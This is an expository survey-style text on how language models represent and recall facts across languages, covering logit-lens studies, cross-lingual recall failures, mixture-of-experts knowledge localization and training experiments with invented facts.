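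Much of the evidence that models favour English internally comes from the logit lens, and other methods give different results. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied three methods to the same vectors in open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The logit lens often favoured English. The tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer, favoured the language of the task. The third method compared each vector with typical vectors for text in each language, and gave English much less weight than the logit lens did.

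Each of these methods has a bias. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it may remove a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues didn't use it. The third method learns the patterns in each input language's vectors, so it tends to detect the language of the prompt. The logit lens can only express a concept as a word, and the nearest word may be English even if the concept isn't. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) notes that the logit lens also can't distinguish Japanese from Chinese, because the two languages share many characters.

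Bayazit and colleagues could not determine which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's internal language directly. But they did find some clear differences between models. On translation tasks that involved no English, Llama 2 often gave English words high probability in the middle and late layers. Aya 23 did this less, and the more multilingual Apertus did it least.

Partial sharing fits the evidence best. Models use many of the same concepts in different languages, especially in the middle layers and for languages with plenty of text, but the language that dominates the training text has a privileged position. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features common to English, French and Chinese had stronger direct connections to English words, while French and Chinese words depended more on additional language-specific features. This suggests that concepts are not fully independent of language.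 But "models think in English" is too strong as a general rule, because a model trained mostly on Chinese leans towards Chinese, and averaging a concept over several languages makes it easier to use. How much models share between languages depends on the model, the layer and the task.

### What sharing implies for errors

Concepts shared between languages can spread false beliefs as easily as true ones. Dumas and colleagues suggest that Western cultural biases may spread this way, although they did not test this. The separate bias neurons suggest that some prejudices do not spread through shared concepts.

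However, a model that shares concepts across languages may not share facts across them. It could have one representation of the Lindholm Bridge and one of the wrong year, 1913, for all languages, but learn the link between them separately from English, Hindi and Swahili pages. The logit lens would then show 1913 in the middle layers in every language, just as it would if the model had stored the link once. Similar activity therefore shows that the languages share a representation of the wrong answer, but they may not share the link that led to it.

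Patching can mislead in the same way. Suppose researchers suppress the features for 1913 and the wrong answer disappears in all languages. Any answer of 1913 depends on those features, however the model stored the date, so the result wouldn't locate the error. The researchers would have to use English prompts to find the link between the bridge and its date, change that link, and then check whether the Hindi and Swahili answers also changed. Even if they did, the researchers might not have found where the error arose. Qian and Scherrer caution that patching shows where information is available to the model, which may not be where the model computed it.

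Researchers have mostly used these methods on tasks that models get right. The study of mathematical reasoning kept only problems with valid reasoning in all six languages, and the question about the opposite of "small" is easy. Qian and Scherrer examined failures, but only ones where the model succeeded in another language, so none of them could be the same in every language.

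## Why does a model know a fact in one language and miss it in another?

A model that names Canada's capital correctly in English but not in Chinese must store the fact in some form. In Chinese, it may fail to identify the country from its name, to retrieve the capital, or to produce the right Chinese word for the answer it has retrieved. Researchers have found evidence for all three failures, though much of it comes from small models.

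### Three stages of recall

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) examines how two models process factual questions, layer by layer. Its dataset, KLAR, contains 2,619 facts in 17 languages. Each fact connects a subject to an object through one of 20 relations, such as "capital" or "religion", and every question ends with "The answer is:". The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in 12 of the languages and the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM in seven. Both models are outdated and very small by current standards.

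To see when each piece of information appears, they compared the vector at the end of an English question with the vector at the end of a question in another language. In some pairs, both questions asked for the capital of Canada. In others, one asked for the capital of Canada and the other asked for the capital of Spain or for something unrelated, such as Spain's official language.

In Llama 2, the vectors for unrelated questions became less similar at about layer 9, which suggests that the model was working out the relation in each question. From layer 12, the vectors for questions about the capital of Canada and the capital of Spain also became less similar, so the model had started to retrieve the particular answer. The vectors for the same question in two languages stayed similar until layer 28, then diverged as the model turned the answer into words of the output language. Wang and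 colleagues call this step the language transition.

| Stage | Llama 2 7B (32 layers) | BLOOM 560M (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the relation | from about layer 9 | from about layer 9 |
| Retrieving the object | 12–28 | 15–19 |
| Language transition | from 28 | from 19 |

The logit lens showed a similar pattern. In the middle layers, the right answer rose in the ranking of possible next words, both in English and in the language of the question. After layer 28, the English word fell in the ranking while the word in the question's language kept rising.

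### Losing the answer in the last layers

Wang and colleagues then looked at questions that a model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. When they asked Llama 2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the middle layers favoured the English word "Ottawa", but the model answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. On average across all such failures, the right answer rose in the middle layers, much as it did when the model succeeded, and the wrong one overtook it only near the end. Wang and colleagues concluded that the language transition was the main point of failure.

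The error could still have an earlier cause, because they tracked the wrong answer only in the language of the question, not in English. Chinese words tend to reach the top of the ranking only in the last layers, so "Toronto" would seem to arrive late even if earlier layers already favoured that city. In the individual cases they published, the right English word did often rank first, but these were all questions about capitals.

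As a remedy, they skipped the last layers. They approximated what those layers do with a linear function

f(h) = Wh + b

where h is the vector at layer 30 of Llama 2 (layer 21 of BLOOM) and f(h) stands in for the vector at the last layer. They estimated W and b separately for each language, using 25 correctly answered questions per relation. If the last layers sometimes spoil a correct answer, a function that captures only their usual behaviour should spoil it less often. Accuracy did rise.

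| Percentage correct | Original | With shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, average of 12 languages | 71.5 | 76.1 |
| Llama 2, English | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| Llama 2, Chinese | 53.9 | 61.4 |
| BLOOM, average of 7 languages | 43.2 | 51.7 |
| BLOOM, English | 46.8 | 58.2 |
| BLOOM, Chinese | 35.5 | 43.9 |

However, the English results don't fit this explanation well. Llama 2's middle layers already lean towards English, so an English answer needs little or no transition, yet English accuracy rose by almost four points. In BLOOM, English gained more than any other language. The shortcut must therefore be correcting something besides the transition between languages. Chinese and Japanese gained about twice as much as English in Llama 2, so a failed transition may still explain part of the difference between languages in that model.

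How often the last step is to blame depends on the task. On factual questions, as mentioned earlier, Lu and colleagues found the correct English answer in the middle layers in only about a fifth of the failures. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* gives a much higher figure for word translation. It starts from 400 common words in Spanish, Hindi and Telugu, and asks two models with 8 billion parameters, Aya 23 and Llama 3.1, to translate them into 36 languages. If the right word appears in some middle layer, in any language except that of the input, the study counts the task as solved. If the final answer is nevertheless wrong, it blames the translation step:

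share of failures due to translation = (solved in a middle layer but wrong at the end) / (all wrong at the end)

This share was above one half in 65% of language pairs for Aya and 78% for Llama. It was highest for low-resource target languages and reached 91% when Llama translated from Spanish into Marathi. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama did about as well as the small one in the middle layers but produced more correct final answers, so the ability to word an answer seems to improve with size. The larger model still lost many answers at the end.

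These shares are probably too high. The study counts a middle layer as correct if it produces the right word in any of dozens of languages, and it checks several layers but only one final answer. The Spanish word "animal" is also the English and Portuguese word, so a layer that merely repeated the input would apparently count as having solved the task. Word translation also depends unusually heavily on wording, because the model doesn't have to recall a fact about the world.

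Lu's figure of a fifth may be too low, however, because the logit lens can miss answers that are present. When Wang and colleagues read off Llama 2's top words at layer 30, they found the right answer to only 43% of the English questions, although the model went on to answer 81% correctly.

With Telugu words, the failures usually started earlier, and translation accounted for only 18% of them. Aya's developers did not train it to follow instructions in Telugu, and it often failed to identify the meaning of the words. Only 25% of them led to a correct word in any middle layer, compared with 85% of the Spanish ones. The steps before the transition also depended partly on the output language. Aya was 33 percentage points more likely to reach the right concept in its middle layers when translating from Spanish into English than into Amharic.

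### When the middle layers diverge

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, trace the problem instead to the middle layers, well before the layers that put the answer into words. They argue that answers become inconsistent when the model processes a question in a form specific to the question's language rather than one shared across languages.

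They tested three sizes of Gemma 2, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and three sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 3 to 32 billion. The questions were multiple-choice and covered reading comprehension in 122 languages, exam knowledge in 15 and common sense in 10. At every fourth layer, Lim and colleagues used the logit lens to compare two probabilities:

log [ p(answer options in the language of the question) / p(the same options in English) ]

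A negative value means the layer favours the English wording, and a positive value means it favours the language of the question. The value was mostly negative in the middle layers of the smaller models, but positive from layer 22 on in the largest Gemma. Plots of the internal vectors gave the same impression. The languages mostly overlapped in the middle layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, but formed tighter separate clusters in the 27-billion-parameter one.

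Models were generally less accurate and less consistent in languages where they moved further from English wording. On the exam questions, the correlation with accuracy was −0.6 for the smallest Qwen and −0.7 for the middle one. The penalty seemed to shrink as models grew. On reading comprehension, the correlation with consistency was −0.4 for the smallest Qwen, −0.2 for the middle one and 0 for the largest. Lim and colleagues suggest that large models have enough capacity to store and retrieve information separately in several languages.

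A correlation across languages could have another cause, such as how much text each language has, so the researchers also changed the models' vectors directly. They used 50 questions to calculate the average difference between a model's vectors for English and for another language, then added this difference while the model answered new questions. Pushing the smallest Gemma towards English made it more accurate and more consistent with English, and pushing it away from English made it less so. The larger models benefited much less. In the largest Qwen, pushing towards English could make answers more consistent but less accurate, as one would expect if it replaced knowledge that the model had in the other language.

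The measurement of the larger models has a weakness, because words in most other languages are split into more tokens than English words, and the later tokens of a word are easier to predict once the earlier ones are known. A large model may just be better at completing these words, which would raise the probability of the native wording without any change in how the model represents the content. Anthropic's comparison of two Claude models also suggests that larger models don't share less between languages, since the larger of the two shared more features.

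Wang and Lim can nevertheless both be right, because they studied different failures. In the multiple-choice tests, the model answers with a letter from A to D in every language, so it has no foreign word to get wrong, and any inconsistency must come from an earlier step. Wang and colleagues asked for names and looked only at facts that the model could recall in English, which made them more likely to find the right answer inside the model and an error in the wording. Their models were also small, and according to Lim, small models rely most on the shared representation. A single model could have both problems, losing one fact before it reaches the shared representation and another after it leaves. Neither study shows what share of failures each problem causes in current models, which are far larger.

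### Recognising the name and the question

To answer a Japanese question using a fact it learned in English, a model first has to recognise that the Japanese name refers to something it knows by an English name. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*. They had 12 open models translate the subjects and objects of the KLAR facts between all 136 pairs of languages, and also asked the models the factual questions. The better a model translated the subjects between two languages, the more often it recalled the same facts correctly in both, with a correlation above 0.7 in every model.

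That correlation could arise because models are better at everything in some languages, so Liu and colleagues also looked at individual facts. When a model could translate neither the subject nor the object in either direction, it recalled the fact correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. Across all facts, Gemma 3 12B did so 64% of the time.

But a complete failure to match the names is too rare to explain most missed facts in the better models. Gemma 3 12B failed to recall a fact in at least one of the two languages in about 127,000 cases, and it could translate neither name in only about 1,000 cases, so these account for at most about 1% of its failures. For the smallest OLMo 2, a model trained mostly on English, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 46%. A model needs only one correct translation out of four to pass this test, so names could still cause failures in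 less obvious ways.

In a stronger test, Liu and colleagues added the subject's English name in brackets after its Japanese, Russian or Arabic name and left the rest of the question unchanged.

| Share of facts recalled correctly | Original question | With English name added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.27 | 0.31 |
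| OLMo 2 13B | 0.43 | 0.56 |

All 12 models improved, especially in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. The smallest models gained most in the multilingual families, but in OLMo the largest model gained most, presumably because it knew many facts in English that it couldn't recall when given a foreign name. Piratla and colleagues found a larger effect when they restored the original names, but their questions were about obscure subjects. A model has probably seen "Canada" in every major script but may have seen the name of a small Indian organisation in only one.

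In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) kept each sentence in English and replaced only the subject with its name in one of 52 other languages. The model still had to answer in English, so it couldn't fail by wording the answer in a foreign language. Even so, its predictions changed, and in most types of model they changed most when the new name was in a different script. The unusual mix of English and another language, such as Tamil, may have caused some of these changes.

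Ai and colleagues also tried to repair the predictions by copying the activity of selected neurons from the all-English sentence. This helped Llama 3.2 1B but not Llama 3.1 8B. In two older types of model, it helped the large versions but not the small ones. These results show no obvious pattern, so names may not cause trouble at the same point in every model.

A model may also recognise every name in a question and still fail to understand the question as a whole. To investigate this, Ravisankar, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Can you map it to English?*, collected multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, and copied a vector from the English run into the failing one. For Italian, they had 148 such questions about short reading passages. Copying the vector near the end of the prompt at layer 14, about halfway through the model,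 corrected 68.9% of the answers.

The English vector may already contain the letter of the answer, so Ravisankar and colleagues also copied vectors from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. In 41.2% of the failures, only the vector from the matching question corrected the answer. In these cases, the rest of the Italian run could reach the right answer once it had the right content, so the error must have arisen in the first half of the model. Qian and Scherrer found much the same result with similar questions in Gemma, but without as strict a control for the answer letter.

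These passages contained the information the model needed, so the experiment tested reading rather than recall of stored facts. The vectors that Ravisankar and colleagues copied may also have held the content of the chosen answer, in which case the model could have gone wrong in Italian when choosing among the options. When they compared vectors without copying them, they found only modest support for the idea that failures come from a poor match with English. In 30 of 33 comparisons, questions the model answered correctly in both languages had more similar vectors than those it answered correctly only in English, but the difference was statistically significant in only eight.

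### Using the gaps to find where a fact is

If a model recalls a fact in some languages and not in others, the successful runs must contain something that the failed ones lack. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used this contrast in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* to search for the parts of a model that recall a given fact. Their method depends on the mixture-of-experts design, which many recent models use. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for every token. Researchers can record which experts the router picked, which is much easier than tracing activity through one large network.

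The study tested GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion. Each has 128 experts per layer, or about 6,000 in total, and uses eight per layer for each token. The 783 questions came from three existing tests and were available in 12 to 42 languages. GLM answered 482 of them correctly in some languages and wrongly in others, and Qwen had mixed results on 419.

One of the questions was which species people most often associate with the first stone tools (*Homo habilis*). For each such question, Bandarkar and colleagues sorted the languages by whether the model answered correctly, and looked for experts that the router gave more weight in the languages with correct answers. To avoid picking experts with a more general function, they subtracted each expert's average weight in each language, ignored the first and last layers, and excluded experts that were prominent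 for many different questions. This left at most 25 experts per question, and usually about 20.

They then disabled these experts and asked the question again.

| Correct answers that became wrong | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts found for this question disabled | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Experts found for a different question disabled | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number of random experts disabled | 5.0% | 4.4% |

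Disabling about 0.3% of the experts removed a large share of the correct answers to one question but had little effect on the others. In GLM, the method found experts to disable for 381 questions, and for 69 of these the model could then no longer answer in any language. In those cases at least, the model must have depended on some of the same parts in every language in which it had known the fact. This supports the view that a model can store a fact in one place and retrieve it more reliably in some languages than in others.

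More than half of the correct answers survived, however, so the model must often have another way to retrieve the fact. This could be a backup shared by all languages or a separate record for some of them. Facts that the model got right in more than 80% of the languages were the hardest to remove. The experts may also do something necessary for recall, such as recognising a name, without storing the fact themselves. When Bandarkar and colleagues increased the router's use of the experts in every language, the answers did not improve. An expert that stores a fact is of little use if earlier layers haven't given it the right input.

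Translations provided a better contrast than English rewordings. With 31 translations of each question, GLM gave mixed results on 158 questions, and disabling the experts removed 50.1% of the correct answers. With 11 English versions, those figures fell to 76 questions and 34.5%. The method can't find the source of a failure that occurs in every language, because there are no successful runs to compare with the failed ones.

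### Repairs as tests of the explanation

Testing repairs can help identify the cause of a failure. If the model lacks the fact, no change in how it answers should help. If it can recall the fact in English and only words the answer badly in another language, it should do well when it works in English and translates the result. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, from June 2026, compares several such ways of answering. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, answered without looking anything up, and all recalled more facts when they could use other languages on the way to an answer.

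The most detailed results are for about 2,000 subjects that have Wikipedia articles in every language in which the researchers asked about them.

| How the model answers | Correct |
|---|---|
| Directly | 54.6% |
| After reasoning in the language of the question | 62.1% |
| By way of English | 66.2% |
| By way of a language it chooses after considering where the fact comes from | 70.4% |
| Most common of 13 answers, all reasoned in the language of the question | 61.2% |
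| Most common of 13 answers, each by way of a different language | 72.3% |
| Most common of 13 answers, each by way of a language it chooses | 75.0% |

Part of the improvement comes from reasoning before answering, and changing the language adds to it. Even on questions asked in English, accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.6% when the model reasoned in English, and to 75.5% when it could choose the language. English isn't always the best choice, so bad translation out of English can't be the whole problem. If it were, reasoning in English would work as well as reasoning in any other language. Access to a fact seems to depend on the language the model uses to retrieve it.

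Asking the question 13 times in the same language and taking the most common answer was no more accurate than a single attempt with reasoning. If the errors on these questions were mostly noise around the right answer, the most common answer should have been right more often.

The models also had many correct answers that they failed to select. For 86.3% of the questions, at least one of the 13 languages led to the right answer. This figure overstates what the models know, because 13 attempts allow for some lucky guesses. But 13 attempts in the language of the question succeeded at least once for only 76.1% of the questions, so the other languages gave access to facts that repeated attempts in the original language did not.

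Training can also test whether the facts were already in the model. *PolyFact*, also from June 2026, compares four ways of training two 7-billion-parameter models on multiple-choice questions about some 56,000 facts in 12 languages. The first trains the model on correct answers in each language separately. The second, DCO, makes the answer probabilities match across languages. The third, CM-Align, uses the model's English behaviour as a guide for the other languages. The fourth, a form of reinforcement learning, rewards each correct answer and adds a bonus if the model is right in all 12 languages.

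They then removed the KLAR questions that overlapped with the training facts and tested the models on the rest, without answer options. Ten of the 17 languages had not been used in training.

| Percentage correct | OLMo 2, trained languages | OLMo 2, other languages | Qwen 2.5, trained languages | Qwen 2.5, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24.6 | 13.3 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Correct answers in each language | 25.9 | 13.0 | 50.5 | 39.9 |
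| Matching probabilities | 30.9 | 17.3 | 47.1 | 35.9 |
| English as a guide | 36.4 | 22.2 | 53.3 | 39.0 |
| Rewards across languages | 33.0 | 19.2 | 57.1 | 44.0 |

The test facts did not appear in the extra training, so the models can't have learned the answers there. They must have become better at producing facts they already had. Using English as the guide worked best for OLMo, which had learned mostly from English text, while rewards across languages worked best for the more multilingual Qwen.

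Still, not all of the improvement comes from better access across languages. With the reward method, OLMo's accuracy in English rose from 62.9% to about 74%, a larger gain in percentage points than the average for the trained languages. Like Wang's shortcut, the method was designed to reduce the gap between languages but also helped where there was no gap. The training may have taught the model to give short, direct answers, which would help in any language.

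*PolyFact* also reports a few analyses of OLMo's internal workings. Before the reward training, the late layers favoured "London" in response to a Spanish question, but the model failed to produce the Spanish name, "Londres". After the training, "Londres" overtook "London". Wang and colleagues described this kind of failed transition, and the training seems to have corrected it here. But the number of English-specific neurons also rose by 38%, so the model may have come to rely more on English rather than on a representation common to all languages. *PolyFact* did not intervene on these neurons, so it is unclear whether they contributed to the better answers.

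Training a model to be more consistent across languages can also increase the mistakes it repeats in all of them. On *PolyFact*'s test questions, the original OLMo gave the right answer in all 12 languages for 1.7% of the facts, and the same wrong answer in all 12 for 1.5%. Training it to match probabilities across languages raised these figures to 6.4% and 4.1%. This method rewards agreement whether or not the answer is true, so it can turn a mistake made in only some languages into a language-invariant failure. The reward method credits only correct answers, and it left the share of facts with the same wrong answer in every language almost unchanged.

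## What in training makes a model store a fact once or once per language?

Tests on a finished model can show that two languages depend on some of the same parts of the model, but not how training led to this. Researchers can seldom check which languages a fact appeared in in the training text, so some train models from scratch on invented facts and choose which language each one appears in.

### An invented world in two languages

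Blum, Filipova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, used tiny transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) with about 2 million parameters. They made up a population and gave each person a year and city of birth and of death. They also made up two languages, each consisting only of sentence patterns filled with random words, mostly five patterns for each kind of fact. The only words the two languages share are the years and the names of people and cities.

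The researchers varied the share of births and deaths that appeared in both languages, rather than only one, from 0% to 30%, while keeping the facts and the amount of text the same. They then gave the model unfinished sentences and checked whether it supplied the right year or city. Some of these sentences were new wordings in the language the model had learned the fact in, and others were in the other language.

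Most models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in. Across languages, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% and rose with the share of facts that appeared in both languages. Even when no fact appeared in both, models still recalled some facts in the other language.

| Kind of fact | Possible answers | Correct in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 20 | 99% |
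| Death year | 30 | 55% |
| Birth city | 100 | about 9% |
| Death city | 100 | about 9% |

These figures average about 43%, close to the bottom of the range. The models at that end transferred birth years between languages almost perfectly but cities hardly at all, so a model can share one kind of fact across languages while storing another separately in each.

### An early split

To see when the languages separate, Blum and colleagues compared checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. One model was trained on data in which 8% of births and deaths appeared in both languages, and the other on data in which 30% did. At checkpoint 282, both models had similar vectors for all sentences that ended in a city. By checkpoint 564, the 8% model had begun to group its vectors by language. By checkpoint 1,100, its vector for a death in Bern was closer to the vector for a death in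 Stuttgart in the same language than to the vector for a death in Bern in the other language. In the 30% model, the two Bern vectors were closer to each other. By checkpoint 14,000, the two models differed starkly.

Blum and colleagues saw the same trends in dozens of models. In one set of runs, training for ten times as long did not improve recall across languages, and neither did ten times as many births and deaths. This suggests that the early phase of training largely determines the outcome. The evidence would be stronger if they had changed the training text after the split and the languages had still stayed separate.

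Their language unification score turns this pattern into a number:

score = average over facts of [ sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X) ]

For a fact that the training text states in both languages, X is the set of vectors for its wordings in one language and Y is the set for the other. The function sim is the average cosine similarity. If wordings in the same language have a similarity of 0.8 and wordings in different languages have a similarity of 0.4, the fact scores 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A score of 1 means a translation is as similar to the original wording as a rewording in the same language is.

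The researchers also calculated the score from gradients, the adjustments that a training example would make to the model's parameters. Sentences with similar gradients change the same parameters. Across training runs, the score's correlation with cross-language accuracy was 0.97 when calculated from vectors and 0.94 when calculated from gradients.

The score is computed from facts that appeared in both languages and predicts recall of facts that appeared in only one, so the result isn't circular. But a larger share of facts in both languages raises the score as well as the accuracy, so the correlation doesn't prove that unification causes the transfer. The result also depends on the measure, since the success of a simple classifier trained to detect the language from the vectors predicted transfer much less well.

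### Why a model keeps languages apart

Blum and colleagues propose that a model separates languages when language is both informative (it helps predict the answer) and extractable (the model can easily recognise it).

Spanish text mentions Spanish cities more often than English text does. A model that hasn't yet learned Alice Brown's birthplace can therefore reduce its error by guessing a Spanish city whenever the sentence is in Spanish. It learns this shortcut early, and the language then dominates its vectors before it has learned individual facts. Mutual information measures how much the language L reveals about the answer A:

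I(L; A) = Σ p(l, a) log [ p(l, a) / (p(l) p(a)) ]

The sum covers every pair of language and answer, and it is zero if the language reveals nothing.

In the invented world, the clue arises by accident. Suppose 1,000 births are split at random between the two languages. With 20 possible years, each year has about 50 births, and a typical split is 28 to 22. With 100 cities, each has only about ten births, and splits as uneven as 7 to 3 are common. For n births and k possible answers, chance produces mutual information between language and answer of roughly (k − 1)/(2n), which is about 0.01 for birth years and 0.05 for cities. Language is therefore about five times as informative about the city as about the birth year, which would explain why birth years transfer and cities don't.

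The design may also have given years an advantage over cities. Birth years and death years don't overlap, so a model can tell from the year, but not from the city, whether an unfamiliar sentence pattern is about a birth or a death. This can't be the main reason, however, because a model that only confused a person's two cities would still be right about half the time.

The researchers tested informativeness directly by adding the same new births and deaths to two versions of the training text. In the balanced version, they put each event in the language that mentioned its year or city less often, and in the imbalanced version, they put it in the language that mentioned its year or city more often. No new event appeared in both languages. Accuracy across languages was consistently lowest with the imbalanced version.

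One experiment tested extractability, or how easily a model can tell which language a text is in, by changing the tokens. In the original setup each word was one token, so almost any token identified the language. The experiment used single characters as tokens instead and compared two versions of the same sentences. One version had both languages in lower case, and the other had the second language in capitals, which made it easy to recognise again. When the same share of facts appeared in both languages, the models trained on all-lower-case text had the highest accuracy across languages.

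Blum and colleagues reproduced the effect without a transformer, in a simple regression model with one input for the language and one for each person. The person alone was enough to determine the answer. When language explained none of the variation in the answers, accuracy across languages was 100%. It fell to 77.9% when language explained 5% of the variation and to 73.3% when it explained 10%, while accuracy within a language stayed at 100%.

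### Larger models and real languages

Real languages have grammar, and they often spell or write the same name differently. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, came closer to real training by mixing 2,048 invented facts into ordinary web text. One was "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". The models read each fact up to 1,000 times in each of two languages, and the researchers fitted the equation

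accuracy in A = α + β₁N₁ + β₂N₂

where N₁ is the number of times the model read the fact in language A, and N₂ the number of times it read it in the other language, B. The ratio β₂/β₁ is the value of one reading in B compared with one in A. The table gives the average for both directions.

| Training languages | Parameters | Value of a reading in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
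| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
| The same, with half of each token's vector in common | 360 million | 82.7% |
| English, and Arabic rewritten in English tokens | 360 million | 12.6% |
| English, and Russian rewritten in English tokens | 360 million | 23.3% |

At 0.9%, a small model has to read a fact about 110 times in Arabic to improve as much in English as it would from reading it once in English. The two copies of English differed only in their token numbers, yet nothing the model learned in one carried over to the other (the negative value is noise). The result was also close to zero when both copies contained the same text apart from the invented facts. In that case the language of a text reveals almost nothing about the answer, so the model can't have stored facts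 separately for each copy because language was informative.

This is probably because Gaber and colleagues gave the second copy separate tokens even for names. In Blum's world, "Alice Brown" is the same in both languages, so the model only has to connect the sentences around the name. With two copies of English, it must first learn that two unrelated tokens mean the same company. This would also explain an apparent conflict between the two studies. Blum's models improved when the languages merely shared letters, but Gaber's did not improve when the researchers spelled Arabic in Latin letters (−0.3%). They improved only when each Arabic word got the tokens of an English word with the same meaning, and shuffling the dictionary that paired the words removed most of the benefit.

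These percentages may be too low for commercial models. Gaber and colleagues made sure no English page appeared alongside its Arabic translation, but web text contains many translated pages. Their equation also assumes that every reading adds the same amount, though later readings add less. Still, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also reports very limited transfer, from English to Persian, under its strictest conditions.

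A fact can also be partly shared. In 39 models with a billion parameters each, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, varied only the token list, which they built for 419, 20, five or two languages. A list for fewer languages has more room for whole words in each. To measure sharing, they disabled the 100 neurons that mattered most for a fact in one language and measured the damage in the other. They divided it by the damage from disabling the second language's own 100 neurons, after subtracting the effect of neurons for a different fact:

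shared fraction = (cross-language damage − control) / (same-language damage − control)

This fraction rose from 0.34 with the 419-language list to 0.56 with the two-language list for English and French, and from 0.10 to 0.33 for English and Arabic. It improved little for Chinese. Each setup had only one training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

Better token lists also made the vectors of translated sentences more similar, but they didn't increase how much adding English training text helped the models predict text in the other language. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that similar representations don't guarantee transfer. Blum's study measured something different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Predicting ordinary text depends mostly on grammar and common phrases, so a model could share more facts without predicting noticeably better. Conversely,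 Gaber's English–Arabic model predicted text slightly better than a model trained on the English half alone, but shared almost no facts between the languages.

Blum and colleagues also tested their score on Gemma 2 2B, a small real model, using questions from ECLeKTic. When they compared a fact that the model carried into another language with one that it didn't, the fact that carried over had the higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The published tests show no significant difference in the first and last layers. Unification is therefore a much weaker predictor of transfer in a real model than in the invented world, where the correlation was 0.97.

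### Following facts through real training runs

EuroLLM, a European model with 1.7 billion parameters, did not show the early split seen in the laboratory. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated the concept-averaging test of Dumas and colleagues at 26 of the model's checkpoints. From early in training, copying in the averaged vector for a concept such as "mill" produced the right word about as often as an ordinary translation prompt did, or more often, in most language pairs, so the model did not start with separate concepts and slowly merge them.

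The benefit was greatest for output in English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, the same order as their shares of the training text. Translation also improved in the last tenth of training, especially for languages with less text. Körner and colleagues suggest that this came from text in several languages at once, but the developers also added much more high-quality text in that phase. Early sharing of concepts is compatible with Gaber's results, because a model can share concepts across languages without sharing the facts that link them.

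*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed record for facts. It follows 1,197 facts in 12 languages through the training of OLMo 7B, an open model whose training text is mostly English and searchable. It measures each fact's frequency by counting the documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

OLMo reached about 80% accuracy in English after 50,000 training steps and improved little after that. At 400,000 steps, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the probability of correct recall. Frequency predicts the recall of individual facts less well. A rule that predicted correct recall only for facts appearing in more than a certain number of documents was right for 82% of facts in English but only 60% in Spanish. In Arabic, the model recalled almost every fact above the threshold,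 and virtually all of the rule's errors were the 209 facts below it that the model also recalled.

Liu and colleagues attribute these successes mainly to transfer from English, most of which happened early in training. The model's vectors for these facts were closer to their English counterparts than its vectors for the rare facts it missed were to theirs. But many of the successes were on questions with few possible answers, such as a place's continent or a person's religion, so some were probably lucky guesses.

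A language's script seemed to matter more than its ancestry. Accuracy in Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off within about 2,000 steps, while accuracy in Catalan, French and Spanish kept improving. It also levelled off early in Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet, and kept improving in Turkish, which is unrelated but uses the Latin alphabet. The comparison is imperfect because a pair such as "France" and "Paris" is spelled the same in English and French, so the researchers couldn't count the two languages separately.

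Script also matters in much larger models. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five models with about 30 to 235 billion parameters on local facts from ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo. After controlling for how well each model reads each language and how hard each set of questions is, they found that a correct answer was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely if the question was in the same script as the fact's source language. Once they accounted for script, it made no significant difference whether the two languages were in the same family, or even the same language.

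Both explanations predict this. A different script makes the language easy to recognise, as in Blum's experiment with capitals, and it gives names different tokens, as in Gaber's copies of English. Names seem to account for only part of the gap. When Bandarkar and colleagues started the model's reasoning with the main name in its original script, accuracy on ECLeKTic rose by 2.1 points for questions in a different script and 0.5 points for the rest. Von Rad's models still transferred less between scripts when the token list was fair to both languages, so a poor token list doesn't explain the gap either.

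### How far a falsehood should spread

A model learns an invented fact the same way it learns a true one or a mistake, so a falsehood should carry over between languages as a true fact does. If only English pages give a date for the Lindholm Bridge, and the date is wrong, a model that stores each fact once should repeat the mistake in every language, while a model that stores facts separately for each language should repeat it only in English.

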